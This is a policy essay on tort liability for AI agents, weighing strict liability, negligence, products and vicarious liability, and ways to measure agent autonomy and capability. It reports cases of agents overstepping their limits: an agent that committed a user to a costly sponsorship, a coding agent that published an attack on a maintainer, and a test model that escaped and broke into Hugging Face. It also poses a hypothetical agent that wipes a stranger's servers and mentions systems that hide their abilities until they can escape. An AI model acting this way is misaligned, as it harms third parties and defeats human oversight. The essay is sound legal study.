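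Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) compares Heyneman to a client who sets a goal for an independent contractor. Because the contractor chooses the methods, the client usually isn't liable for them. Yao would instead blame the companies that let the agent make large commitments without a spending cap or a request for approval. Heyneman would share the blame if he had knowingly given the agent authority to sign contracts.

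An agent may also pursue an aim that nobody gave it. In that case, Yao borrows the rule that an employer isn't liable for an employee who abandons the job for their own purposes, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Some incidents involve both assigned and unassigned aims. In February 2026, a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to find bugs and blog about its work, but hadn't reviewed the post.

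A court would tell these situations apart by reading the agent's log. It would check whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps led from that goal to the harmful act, whether the act was within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent had crossed a high-risk threshold without asking. The company most likely to be sued often controls the log, so Yao would let courts hold missing or incomplete records against that company.

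A weakness of the comparison with contractors and employees is that the victim of a careless contractor can sue the contractor, but an AI agent has no money to pay damages. Yao therefore has to shift the liability to a company, and the old rules don't settle whether that should be the model's developer or the customer who built the loop. I am inclined to hold the customer liable for a missing approval step and the developer liable for a model that attacks people unprompted, but many cases will involve both.

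 Joint and several liability at least spares the victim from waiting while the companies use the log to divide the bill.

### Measuring autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, ranks agents by the user's role. The user directs every action at level 1, works alongside the agent at level 2, mainly advises it at level 3, approves certain steps at level 4, and can only watch at level 5. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a very capable model can run at any level. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which each agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A customer who added a payment tool would then need a new certificate.

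The levels of driving automation are a precedent, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites them as a scale that can anchor regulation. But scales for AI agents often mix autonomy with generality and capability. One scale collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) defines level 1 as performing a single automated task and level 2 as performing a range of them, which is a measure of generality. A driverless taxi could be at level 1 because it has one task, or at level 5 because nobody supervises it. Most evaluations of autonomy also rely on capability benchmarks, so a court that used them might count capability twice.

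Because Aguirre's definition depends on what a system can do, usage records would understate the system's autonomy. In an Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only one in a thousand turns by the company's coding agent lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised.

It is also unclear how much oversight is "significant", because software can monitor a great deal while people review very little. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). An automatic monitor blocked about 0.002 per cent of them. Other software flags roughly 100,000 conversations a week, and about 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

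Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development that month. Claude led a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt while people supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude itself made the ratings, so a regulator would want someone else to check them. Independent evaluators could do this, and Anthropic promises them access in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

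### Measuring capability

The best-known measure is the time horizon developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. An AI agent then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Task length here reflects how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent can run alone.

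A legal trigger set at a time horizon of, say, 24 hours would be hard to apply. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model could be well below the threshold or far above it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of progress barely changed.

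A lower trigger also has a problem, because a model could cross it after only a slight improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as easy for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is much harder, even though both are tenfold increases.

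AI agents perform worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Both figures are for October 2026 and had at least doubled since March, though researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons at 80 per cent reliability and finds that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal ones for the same models. A law that uses capability as a trigger would have to specify the tasks, the success rate and the framework around the model, because each can greatly change the measured capability.

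### Measuring generality

Breadth has no equally established measure. A regulator could estimate a separate horizon for each of many fields and count the fields in which a model matches experts. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, so the result would depend heavily on which fields were chosen.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. The models kept improving at work that a computer can check, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could cite such results to argue that its model falls short of experts "across a broad range of tasks". The same generation of models has produced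 new mathematics, so the argument would depend on how many weaknesses a system may have and still count as general.

Aguirre's other test of generality is whether a model succeeds at tasks nobody trained it for. The range of tasks it can do is a better test, because Aguirre's could become harder to apply as developers train on more kinds of work. A model trained separately for every office job would have few untrained tasks left to be tested on, yet it would be broad in every way that matters to the public.

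### Vague boundaries and the burden of proof

These measurements are too imprecise for a sharp legal threshold. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* concedes that its categories are points on continuous spectra, and that there is no single "human level" because people differ so much. This makes a trigger based on matching human experts hard to define.

Aguirre's main answer is to make the developer prove that a safe harbour applies. A company that says its model is passive might claim in its safety case that the model almost never completes a long task alone, and support this with tests in the best available agent frameworks. If the model failed all of 299 varied tasks, and each was an independent trial, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the model's success rate on such tasks was below 1 per cent, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Repeating the same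 few tasks would prove much less, because the result can depend heavily on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

An auditor would also have to check that the company had tried hard to make the model succeed. This is a reasonable burden for a large developer, which knows the model best and can afford the tests. METR's evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks.

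If a developer never claims a safe harbour, a court still has to decide whether the system was general, capable and autonomous enough for strict liability. Aguirre leaves this to future standards. A legislature could instead presume that any large general-purpose model has all three properties until its developer proves otherwise. The developer, rather than the victim, would then bear the risk of the vague definitions.

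### Designing around the rule

Developers will have a reason to build systems that fall just outside the boundaries. Aguirre wants some of this, since a system that is narrower or truly can't act alone is safer.

Other changes would be cosmetic. A company could sell a passive model while a partner sells the agent loop, divide one general agent into a dozen "narrow" modules, or have an employee click "approve" on every action. The phrase "even under modest modification" covers the first of these, and a regulator could address the second by assessing the modules together. The approval button is harder to address because, as Yao warns, users may get used to confirmation requests, in which case they would approve almost anything. A regulator could test for this by inserting harmful actions and counting how many the reviewers stopped.

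### Narrow systems that can do great harm

A narrow, passive AI that designs viruses can still help someone kill a great many people. *Keep the Future Human* acknowledges in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier. But the note concerns regulation, and under the liability rule the same system could qualify for two safe harbours and return to fault-based liability.

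A list of especially dangerous fields could close that gap, with strict liability for expert systems in those fields whatever their autonomy or generality. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, and it would omit dangers nobody had foreseen. A trading bot is also a hard case because it is narrow and autonomous and might disrupt a market before anyone could intervene. Financial regulators already have rules for automated trading, so it may be best to rely on them, as Aguirre would rely on the specialist regulator for cars.

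## Strict liability or negligence

Aguirre would make companies strictly liable for the harm that highly autonomous, general and capable systems do. He would do this by statute, but American courts could reach a similar result without one, because they already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities. Legal scholars disagree about whether they should. The main alternative is negligence, or liability for carelessness, so far the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. Ketan Ramakrishnan defends it most fully in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026).

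### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

State judges make most American tort law, and many follow the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the law. The second Restatement gives judges six factors to weigh, none of them decisive. The table applies them to training and deploying a highly autonomous, general and capable system.

| Factor | How it applies |
|---|---|
| High risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Probably met if the system can hack or help make weapons, though nobody has reliable accident rates |
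| Harm likely to be great | Met for the worst failures, partly because many copies can make the same mistake |
| Reasonable care can't remove the risk | Met, on present safety methods |
| Activity not in common usage | Met for training, doubtful for deployment |
| Activity unsuited to its location | Depends on whether the system is connected to the internet |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed, and hard to show for a widely useful system |

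Location matters for blasting because a quarry can be miles from the nearest house. An agent with an internet connection can reach other people's computers from anywhere, so the nearest equivalent of a remote quarry is a machine with no outside connection.

Under the third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if it meets two requirements. It must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposed that courts put advanced AI in this category. Weil considers the second requirement clearly met because so few organisations have the computing power to train a frontier model. He expects more argument about the first.

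The second requirement may be harder to meet than he suggests. Under the Restatement's commentary, power lines and gas mains are in common usage even where a single company runs them, because they reach most of the community. Frontier models now reach many people too. Ramakrishnan adds that more developers will soon be able to build models with dangerous capabilities, which will make it harder to call the activity uncommon.

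As for the first requirement, OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. But courts have generally refused to apply strict liability to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. In gun cases, they have reasoned that the danger lies in misusing the gun, not in selling it. A case about a weapon made with a chatbot's advice looks much like a gun case. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computers unprompted is more like an escaped tiger, because no criminal comes between the developer and the harm.

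The harm must also be physical, which makes the rule hard to apply to stolen data or lost money. A court could extend the rule, especially if a cyberattack shut down a hospital or a power station, but that would change the law. A legislature could settle the matter more simply. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models abnormally dangerous, and would stop developers from using the model's autonomous action as a defence.

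### The case for strict liability

Careful developers can still release dangerous systems. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Keith Porcaro (2026) compares advanced AI to dynamite, which people need for tunnels and mines but can always throw debris somewhere unexpected. Models are getting better at breaking into computers, and guardrails are bound to be imperfect because users can type anything and models don't always respond the same way. His main example is OpenAI's escaped test model, which broke into the AI company Hugging Face and other services in July 2026.

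Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that following best practice may not be enough because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem. Anthropic told California lawmakers much the same thing, describing best practices as "the subject of original scientific research". Sometimes the responsible choice is to wait until safety methods improve.

A negligence rule may give developers little reason to delay training or releasing a model. If a driver hits someone with an SUV, Weil points out, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. He expects courts to treat AI similarly, by examining a developer's tests and safeguards but not its decision to train or release the model. A developer that had done all the standard testing would then probably escape liability if a criminal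 bypassed the model's guardrails to run a huge scam, even if its engineers had known the guardrails were weak.

An outsider would also struggle to prove carelessness, because the records and most of the experts are inside the company. Even independent evaluators have often worked at the leading labs, may still own shares in them, and rely on them for access to models. Porcaro notes that under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care requires.

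Finally, a company that doesn't pay for the harm it causes has too little reason to prevent it. Suppose a release would earn a developer $200 million but, even with the usual precautions, carry a one-in-ten chance of causing $3 billion in damage to strangers. The expected damage is $300 million. If negligence law requires only the usual precautions, the developer owes nothing and releases the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $100 million, so it would wait until it could reduce the risk. A release with the same risk that earned $1 billion would go ahead under either rule. Weil argues that strict liability therefore slows AI development only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when society should want developers to be cautious.

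Some supporters of strict liability argue from fairness rather than incentives. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that someone who hands a task to a machine has chosen to withhold the care that only a person can give. On this view, they owe compensation for the resulting harm even if using the machine was reasonable.

### Benefits that developers can't charge for

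Ramakrishnan thinks most legal scholars are too hostile to negligence, partly because they were writing about narrow systems such as self-driving cars. He prefers a general rule to a specialised one because a frontier model does so many things. He objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, although they don't receive all the benefits they create.

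Suppose the release in the earlier example would also be worth $400 million to people who never pay the developer. The total benefit would be $600 million, twice the expected damage, but strict liability would still prevent the release. Something similar may have happened with vaccines, which some manufacturers probably stopped making because of the risk of lawsuits.

Ramakrishnan reports that Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would solve this with subsidies. A $400 million grant for releasing the model would restore the developer's incentive to release it. But developers also decide which questions a model should answer. If one answer in ten million about medicine doses leads to a $5 million claim, each answer costs the developer an average of 50 cents. A developer that earns less than 50 cents per answer would do better to make the model refuse, even if the answers help most people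 who ask. A flat grant wouldn't change this, because the developer would receive it either way. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answer, which would take far more expertise than it is likely to have.

This is a strong argument against strict liability for everything a chatbot tells people, but a much weaker one when an agent damages a stranger's property. Patients lose something valuable if strict liability makes developers too cautious about medical advice, but little is lost if it makes them too cautious about agents breaking into computers. Aguirre's rule would also leave narrow and passive systems, such as a specialised diagnostic tool, under fault-based liability. The objection still applies to general agents that give medical advice as part of their work, because the rule would cover them.

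### Responsibility for what users do

Strict liability for all misuse would make a developer liable if its model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to hack a cryptocurrency wallet and stole the money in it. Ramakrishnan thinks almost no court would hold a developer liable merely for releasing a model that teaches well. The same rule would make a developer pay if a university carelessly fine-tuned the developer's model and the fine-tuned version misdiagnosed a patient. General models have so many possible uses that developers can't foresee all the ways people might abuse them, and insurers can't easily price the risk.

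Weil's version is narrower. Someone who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for foreseeable harm that comes from what makes tigers dangerous, but a visitor who trips over the tiger's water bowl would have to prove negligence. Similarly, a developer would be strictly liable only for the kinds of harm that make advanced AI abnormally dangerous, and presumably not for harm that results from good programming lessons.

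Ramakrishnan replies that courts would struggle to separate dangerous capabilities from ordinary ones. Running a long cyberattack without human help may count as abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether finding flaws in complicated code would, or in simple code. These abilities create different amounts of risk, and negligence law already requires more care where the risk is greater. A model that finds flaws can also help defenders repair them. Once many such models are available, releasing another might prevent more attacks than it enables, and strict liability would ignore that benefit.

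A fixed list of dangerous capabilities would be cruder than a jury's judgement, but developers could read it before they released anything. Under a negligence rule, they would often learn what the law required of them only after a trial.

### Can releasing a model be negligent?

Much of the disagreement depends on whether courts would question the decision to release a model. In a July 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that scientists cannot yet predict or prevent. In those cases, he writes, there is "simply no reasonable precaution" that a court could say the developer should have taken.

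Ramakrishnan answers that not releasing the model is a precaution. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case about a cricket ball that struck a passer-by, Lord Reid said that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. Society tolerates the risks of ordinary driving, so courts don't question a driver's decision to make a pointless trip, but it doesn't similarly tolerate the release of an AI system that might do something terrible.

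If he is right, a negligence rule could lead to the correct result in both versions of the $3 billion example. A court would find the release unreasonable when the total benefit was $200 million and reasonable when it was $600 million. But the court would have to estimate those figures after an accident, and the benefits to people who never pay for the model may be almost impossible to measure. Courts sometimes avoid such questions by ruling that the company had no duty.

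Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had used the defence Weil fears, that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, but the first major lawsuits are recent. The developers claimed instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. Weil also worries about this kind of defence, in which a developer says it did the usual tests.

### Looking for risks, and proving what caused the harm

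Any liability rule can discourage a company from looking for problems. If a lab tests its model thoroughly, a plaintiff's lawyer may later use the test results to show that the lab knew about a danger. The lab may then have to pay punitive damages as well as compensation. Strict liability would not remove this risk, because juries could still award punitive damages for reckless conduct.

Strict liability could lead companies to make some worse choices. A company that lets customers use a model only through its own servers can keep records, and after a cyberattack those records may show that the attacker used its model. If the company publishes the weights instead, victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Under both rules, the company benefits from leaving less evidence. But under negligence, a jury can also count the riskier form of release against the company, which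 Ramakrishnan sees as an advantage.

Negligence trials can also reveal useful facts, because the plaintiff has to investigate what the company did. Lawsuits over defective cars have helped start safety recalls. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Under strict liability, plaintiffs would have less reason to look for such evidence, though they would still want it for punitive damages claims.

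A plaintiff suing for negligence must also prove causation. If the lab skipped a test and the model hurt someone, the plaintiff must show that the test would probably have prevented the injury. Weil argues that this may be difficult, because nobody can trace how a model arrived at its behaviour.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In an earlier case, a ship's captain didn't turn back for a crew member last seen more than five hours before. Nobody could know whether a search would have saved him, but the court ordered full compensation.

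These decisions show that judges can help plaintiffs, but other judges may not. Under strict liability, the victim would not have to connect the injury to a skipped test, but would still have to prove that the developer's model caused it. Ramakrishnan suspects that some judges might be stricter about that proof if fault were irrelevant.

He also argues that negligence gives a developer better incentives when the possible harm exceeds everything it owns. He doesn't claim that negligence is wholly better at bringing out evidence, because each rule discourages disclosure in its own way. One of his remedies is to make developers pay extra damages if they failed to investigate or disclose the harm they caused. He wants regulators to be able to check that developers are looking for risks before anyone gets hurt. In 2024 he argued that such regulation might be premature and that tort law was the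 better starting point, but he changed his mind as dangerous capabilities began to emerge.

### A malfunction rule

Ramakrishnan would add a malfunction rule to negligence, because he accepts that some victims shouldn't have to prove what went wrong inside the lab. If a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, for example, its behaviour is good evidence that the developer was careless.

The malfunction rule resembles the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel of flour falls from a warehouse window onto someone in the street, the victim needn't show who dropped it, because barrels rarely fall from windows unless someone has been careless. The jury may infer negligence from the accident. Under the malfunction rule, a jury could infer negligence from a model's clearly flawed behaviour, without expert witnesses. A stronger version would require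 the developer to prove that it had been careful.

A court would need to define "malfunction". Ramakrishnan suggests defining it as behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or that violates a clear public expectation of safety. Another possible definition is behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions.

Mark Geistfeld's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026) shows why the last definition is risky. Developers write safety goals such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so every accident these goals were meant to prevent counts as a departure from the developer's intentions. If each one brought strict liability, developers would pay a "perfection tax" for having safety goals at all. Ramakrishnan's rule would remove most of this cost because the developer could still avoid liability by showing it had taken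 reasonable care. For the same reason, it would help victims less than strict liability when a careful developer's model malfunctions.

Other scholars would choose the rule according to how the AI is used. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence to some AI harms and products liability, strict liability or special legislation to others. Kyle Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks what kind of risk remains after reasonable care, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He rejects strict liability for AI financial advice because a market crash hurts all customers at once and the adviser can't prevent it. An agent that damages computers is a better candidate, since its developer can make it safer. Insurance could still be difficult, because a flaw in one model may cause thousands of its copies to fail together.

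### Products liability

Products liability lets people injured by a defective product sue its maker and anyone else who sold it. A product can be defective because the factory made one item badly, because the whole design is unsafe, or because it lacks an adequate warning. Liability for the first kind of defect is strict, while liability for the other two is often close to negligence. In many states, for instance, a court decides whether a design is defective by comparing its risks and benefits with those of a safer alternative.

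Courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was one. Ramakrishnan points out that even if other courts agree, strict product liability covers only products that a company has sold or distributed commercially. It wouldn't apply if a thief stole a model's weights from a poorly protected server, or if a company's agent caused damage while working inside the company. It probably also wouldn't apply to weights that a developer published without a commercial motive. This gap is serious because developers often use their most powerful models internally before selling them.

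The idea of a design defect also fits AI poorly. Engineers choose a car's brakes, but training finds a model's weights by trial and error. A developer might have been careless by testing too little or by having too few employees review suspicious activity, and neither is a design flaw. A jury that has to compare the product with "an alternative design" may overlook these failures.

Some courts ask instead whether a product was as safe as its buyers expected. This test can fail to protect people harmed by a product that someone else bought. Victims of the Oklahoma City bombing sued a company whose fertiliser they believed was used in the bomb, but a federal court dismissed the claim because they couldn't show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Similarly, an AI agent that cuts a business's costs by using other people's computers without permission might meet that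 business's expectations. Courts could ask what the public is entitled to expect, as European law arguably does, but American courts would have to change their test.

### Vicarious liability and the reasonable machine

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. Some scholars would apply this rule to AI agents, so that the developer or user would pay whenever an agent did something that would be a tort if a person did it.

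Whether the rule applies depends on the agent's job. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, the fraud probably falls outside that job. Published weights are another problem. If a stranger downloads them and runs an agent, it isn't working for the original developer, so the rule wouldn't make the developer liable for everything the agent does.

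Vicarious liability can also focus attention on the wrong party. Suppose a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made up the answer, a court might call the model negligent. If it copied the answer from a bad database supplied by its developer, the model may have behaved reasonably, in which case the developer would escape vicarious liability despite having caused the error. Ramakrishnan thinks courts should ask in both cases whether the developer acted reasonably.

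Courts would also need a standard of conduct for machines. Deliberate acts are fairly easy to judge. If an AI agent hires a hitman to achieve some goal, a court can find that it acted intentionally without deciding whether it is conscious. Carelessness is harder to judge, because a model may produce a diagnosis without any reasoning that a court can assess.

A court could compare the model's error rate with that of competent doctors. If competent doctors miss a disease in 5 per cent of cases and the model misses it in 8 per cent, the model falls below the standard. But once nearly every doctor uses the same model, the comparison becomes circular, because the doctors' error rate is the model's own. A general agent may have no obvious human counterpart. If a household assistant that manages the heating, locks and shopping burns down the house, a court could compare it with a caretaker, an electrician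 or other AI assistants, and each comparison might give a different answer.

A court that compared agents only with one another would have to decide whether to group them by model, by task or by the software around the model, which a customer may have added. Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to choose. The difficulty is greatest for the general systems Aguirre has in mind, since a narrow system has a definite job at which its performance can be measured.

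### One break-in under four rules

A marketing firm asks an AI agent to reduce its web-hosting bill. The agent finds a password that a dental supplier has accidentally left online, logs in to the supplier's servers and wipes them to make room for the marketing firm's website, permanently damaging several machines. The supplier spends $400,000 replacing them and loses $1.6 million in sales. Before releasing the agent, its developer had run the usual safety tests, trained it to refuse break-ins and added the same kind of automatic monitor that its competitors use.

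| Rule | What the supplier must show, besides causation and loss | Does following industry practice protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity | Developing or running such agents is abnormally dangerous | No |
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care | Often, but not always |
| Products liability | The agent was a product with a defect | Partly, if it shows that no safer design was practical |
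| Vicarious liability | The agent committed a wrong while working for the developer | No |

Strict liability is the simplest route if the court accepts that the activity qualifies, though such a ruling would be new. The damaged machines meet the physical harm requirement, and the supplier can usually claim the lost sales too, because they resulted from damage to its property. Under Aguirre's statute, the supplier would instead have to show that the agent was highly autonomous, general and capable. It could then collect the full $2 million from the developer or the hosting company, unless a safe harbour applied. The marketing firm would not be liable under the statute if it was only an end user.

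Under ordinary negligence, the developer has a good but not certain defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for going to sea without working radios, which would have warned them of a storm. Most tugs didn't carry such radios, but the court reasoned that an entire industry can be careless. The supplier could argue that the developer should have blocked the agent from any computer its customer hadn't approved, but it would have to show that this precaution was reasonable and would have stopped the break-in. Alternatively, it could argue that nobody should have released the agent at all.

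Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would improve the supplier's chances considerably. A person who broke into the servers and wiped them would be committing a crime, so the supplier could take its case to a jury without proving a specific mistake by the developer. The jury would still hear about the tests and the monitor, and might decide that the developer had done enough. Unlike strict liability, the rule would then leave the supplier with the $2 million loss, although the supplier had no part in the decision to use the agent.

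Under products liability, the supplier could argue for the list of approved computers again, this time as a safer design. The developer would reply that the list makes the agent less useful, since an agent often has to visit websites that nobody has approved in advance. If the developer had been using the agent on its own hosting bill, the supplier would probably have no products claim, even though the damage was the same.

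To apply vicarious liability, a court would first have to decide whom the agent was working for. The marketing firm set the task, while the developer trained the agent and may still have been running it on its own servers. The break-in served the task, so it might fall within the agent's job. Wiping someone else's servers on purpose is an obvious wrong, so the court wouldn't need a standard of care. It would need one if a mislabelled record had led the agent to mistake the supplier's servers for the marketing firm's, since a human administrator might have made the same mistake.

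The supplier would have a much weaker claim if the agent had only looked around, leaving the machines and data intact. It might still spend $50,000 finding out what had happened and changing its passwords. Existing tort law generally does not compensate that kind of loss, and none of the four rules would do so without a further change in the law. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could address this by borrowing from the federal law against computer break-ins and requiring developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that would violate it.

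## Harms too large to pay for

A large AI company could easily pay damages for a $2 million break-in. But some of the systems that worry Aguirre could do more damage than their developers could pay for, or kill everyone who could sue.

### Why bankruptcy weakens deterrence

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and its next release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $20 million. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected damage by $500 million but save the company only $10 million. If the precaution costs $100 million, the company has no financial reason to take it.

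Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence rule in such cases. Under that rule, taking the required precaution would save the company the full $20 million, but the precaution would still cost much more than that.

Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Its managers may fear bankruptcy, but the company goes bankrupt whether the damage is $20 billion or $10 trillion, so it gains nothing by making the worst case less bad. Joint and several liability helps a little by letting victims collect from other companies too, but Weil estimates that it raises the largest payable harm by less than a factor of ten. If a catastrophe kills everyone or destroys the courts, nobody will collect damages under any liability rule.

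### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil proposes collecting the money earlier through a new use of punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. When an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, the court would also charge the developer for the risk of a related catastrophe that didn't happen.

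Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an agent will escape from its test network and disable a hospital's computers. There is also a 1 in 100,000 chance that it will escape, spread and do $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 trillion ÷ 100,000, or $100 million. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages in the hospital case, the developer would expect to pay $10 billion ÷ 100, which is also $100 million. In general:

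punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance of the smaller harm

Weil would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. Stronger containment meets this condition. If it halved the chances of both harms, the developer's expected punitive damages would fall to $50 million, and so would the expected cost of the catastrophe. Blocking the agent from hospital networks doesn't meet it, because that might protect the hospital without making the catastrophe less likely.

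American courts can't easily do this now. They award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. Judges could not change these rules for AI alone, so he thinks legislation is more likely to succeed. A legislature could also announce the rule before the first accident, while a court has to wait for a case.

### Problems with Weil's formula

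Even a legislature would have to work within the US Constitution. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a $145 million punitive award in a case with $1 million in compensation, and wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If the hospital in the example lost $50 million, a ninefold award would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of the $10 billion Weil's formula requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit. Weil's award would be for harm to outsiders that hasn't happened. A statute that set out the formula would give developers fair warning, but courts might still strike it down under these precedents.

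The formula also needs probabilities that nobody knows. The table keeps the $10 trillion catastrophe and the 1 in 100 chance of the smaller harm:

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost | Punitive damages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $1 billion |

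Experts could easily disagree by this much. In the top row, the award would bankrupt almost any developer, which brings back the original problem. If small harms were more frequent, each award would be smaller, because the developer would pay in more cases.

AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* suggests that the US government could improve the estimates by describing hypothetical AI catastrophes to insurers and asking what losses each would cause. The government's terrorism insurance programme already does this for hypothetical attacks, such as a bomb in a shipping container that destroys much of a port. A court would probably learn more from these exercises about the cost of a catastrophe than about its probability.

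Some catastrophes may have no smaller precursor like the hospital case, because a system might behave well until it was strong enough to escape for good. Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly if developers expect few warning incidents. Several occurred in 2026, including one in which an OpenAI test model broke into Hugging Face. The proposal therefore looks more useful against escaping agents than against a system that deliberately hides its abilities.

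A developer might also learn to prevent only the small harms. Suppose it blocks access to hospital networks, which halves the chance of the smaller harm to 1 in 200 but leaves the catastrophe just as likely. A court that knew this would double the award to $20 billion, so the developer's expected liability would stay the same. But the court would have to realise that only one risk had fallen, and a developer that prevented every small harm would never come before a court. Weil acknowledges this danger and wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks rise and fall together.

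### The nuclear model

Nuclear power has had a similar problem since the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American reactor must carry private insurance ($500 million per site in 2024). If an accident costs more, the owners of all such reactors contribute to a shared fund, up to a total of about $16 billion. Liability ends there, and Congress decides whether to provide more. The operator's insurance pays even if a supplier caused the accident.

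*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute could define them by the amount of damage, the type of failure or the target, such as critical infrastructure. The developer of a frontier model would be strictly liable for these events, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer.

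Exclusive liability is the opposite of Aguirre's joint and several liability. Trout prefers it because it reduces litigation and spares insurers from covering the same accident for several companies. Victims don't need other defendants if an insurer is certain to pay. However, a careless customer or hosting company would owe victims nothing. Trout replies that the developer can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially when a system is highly autonomous.

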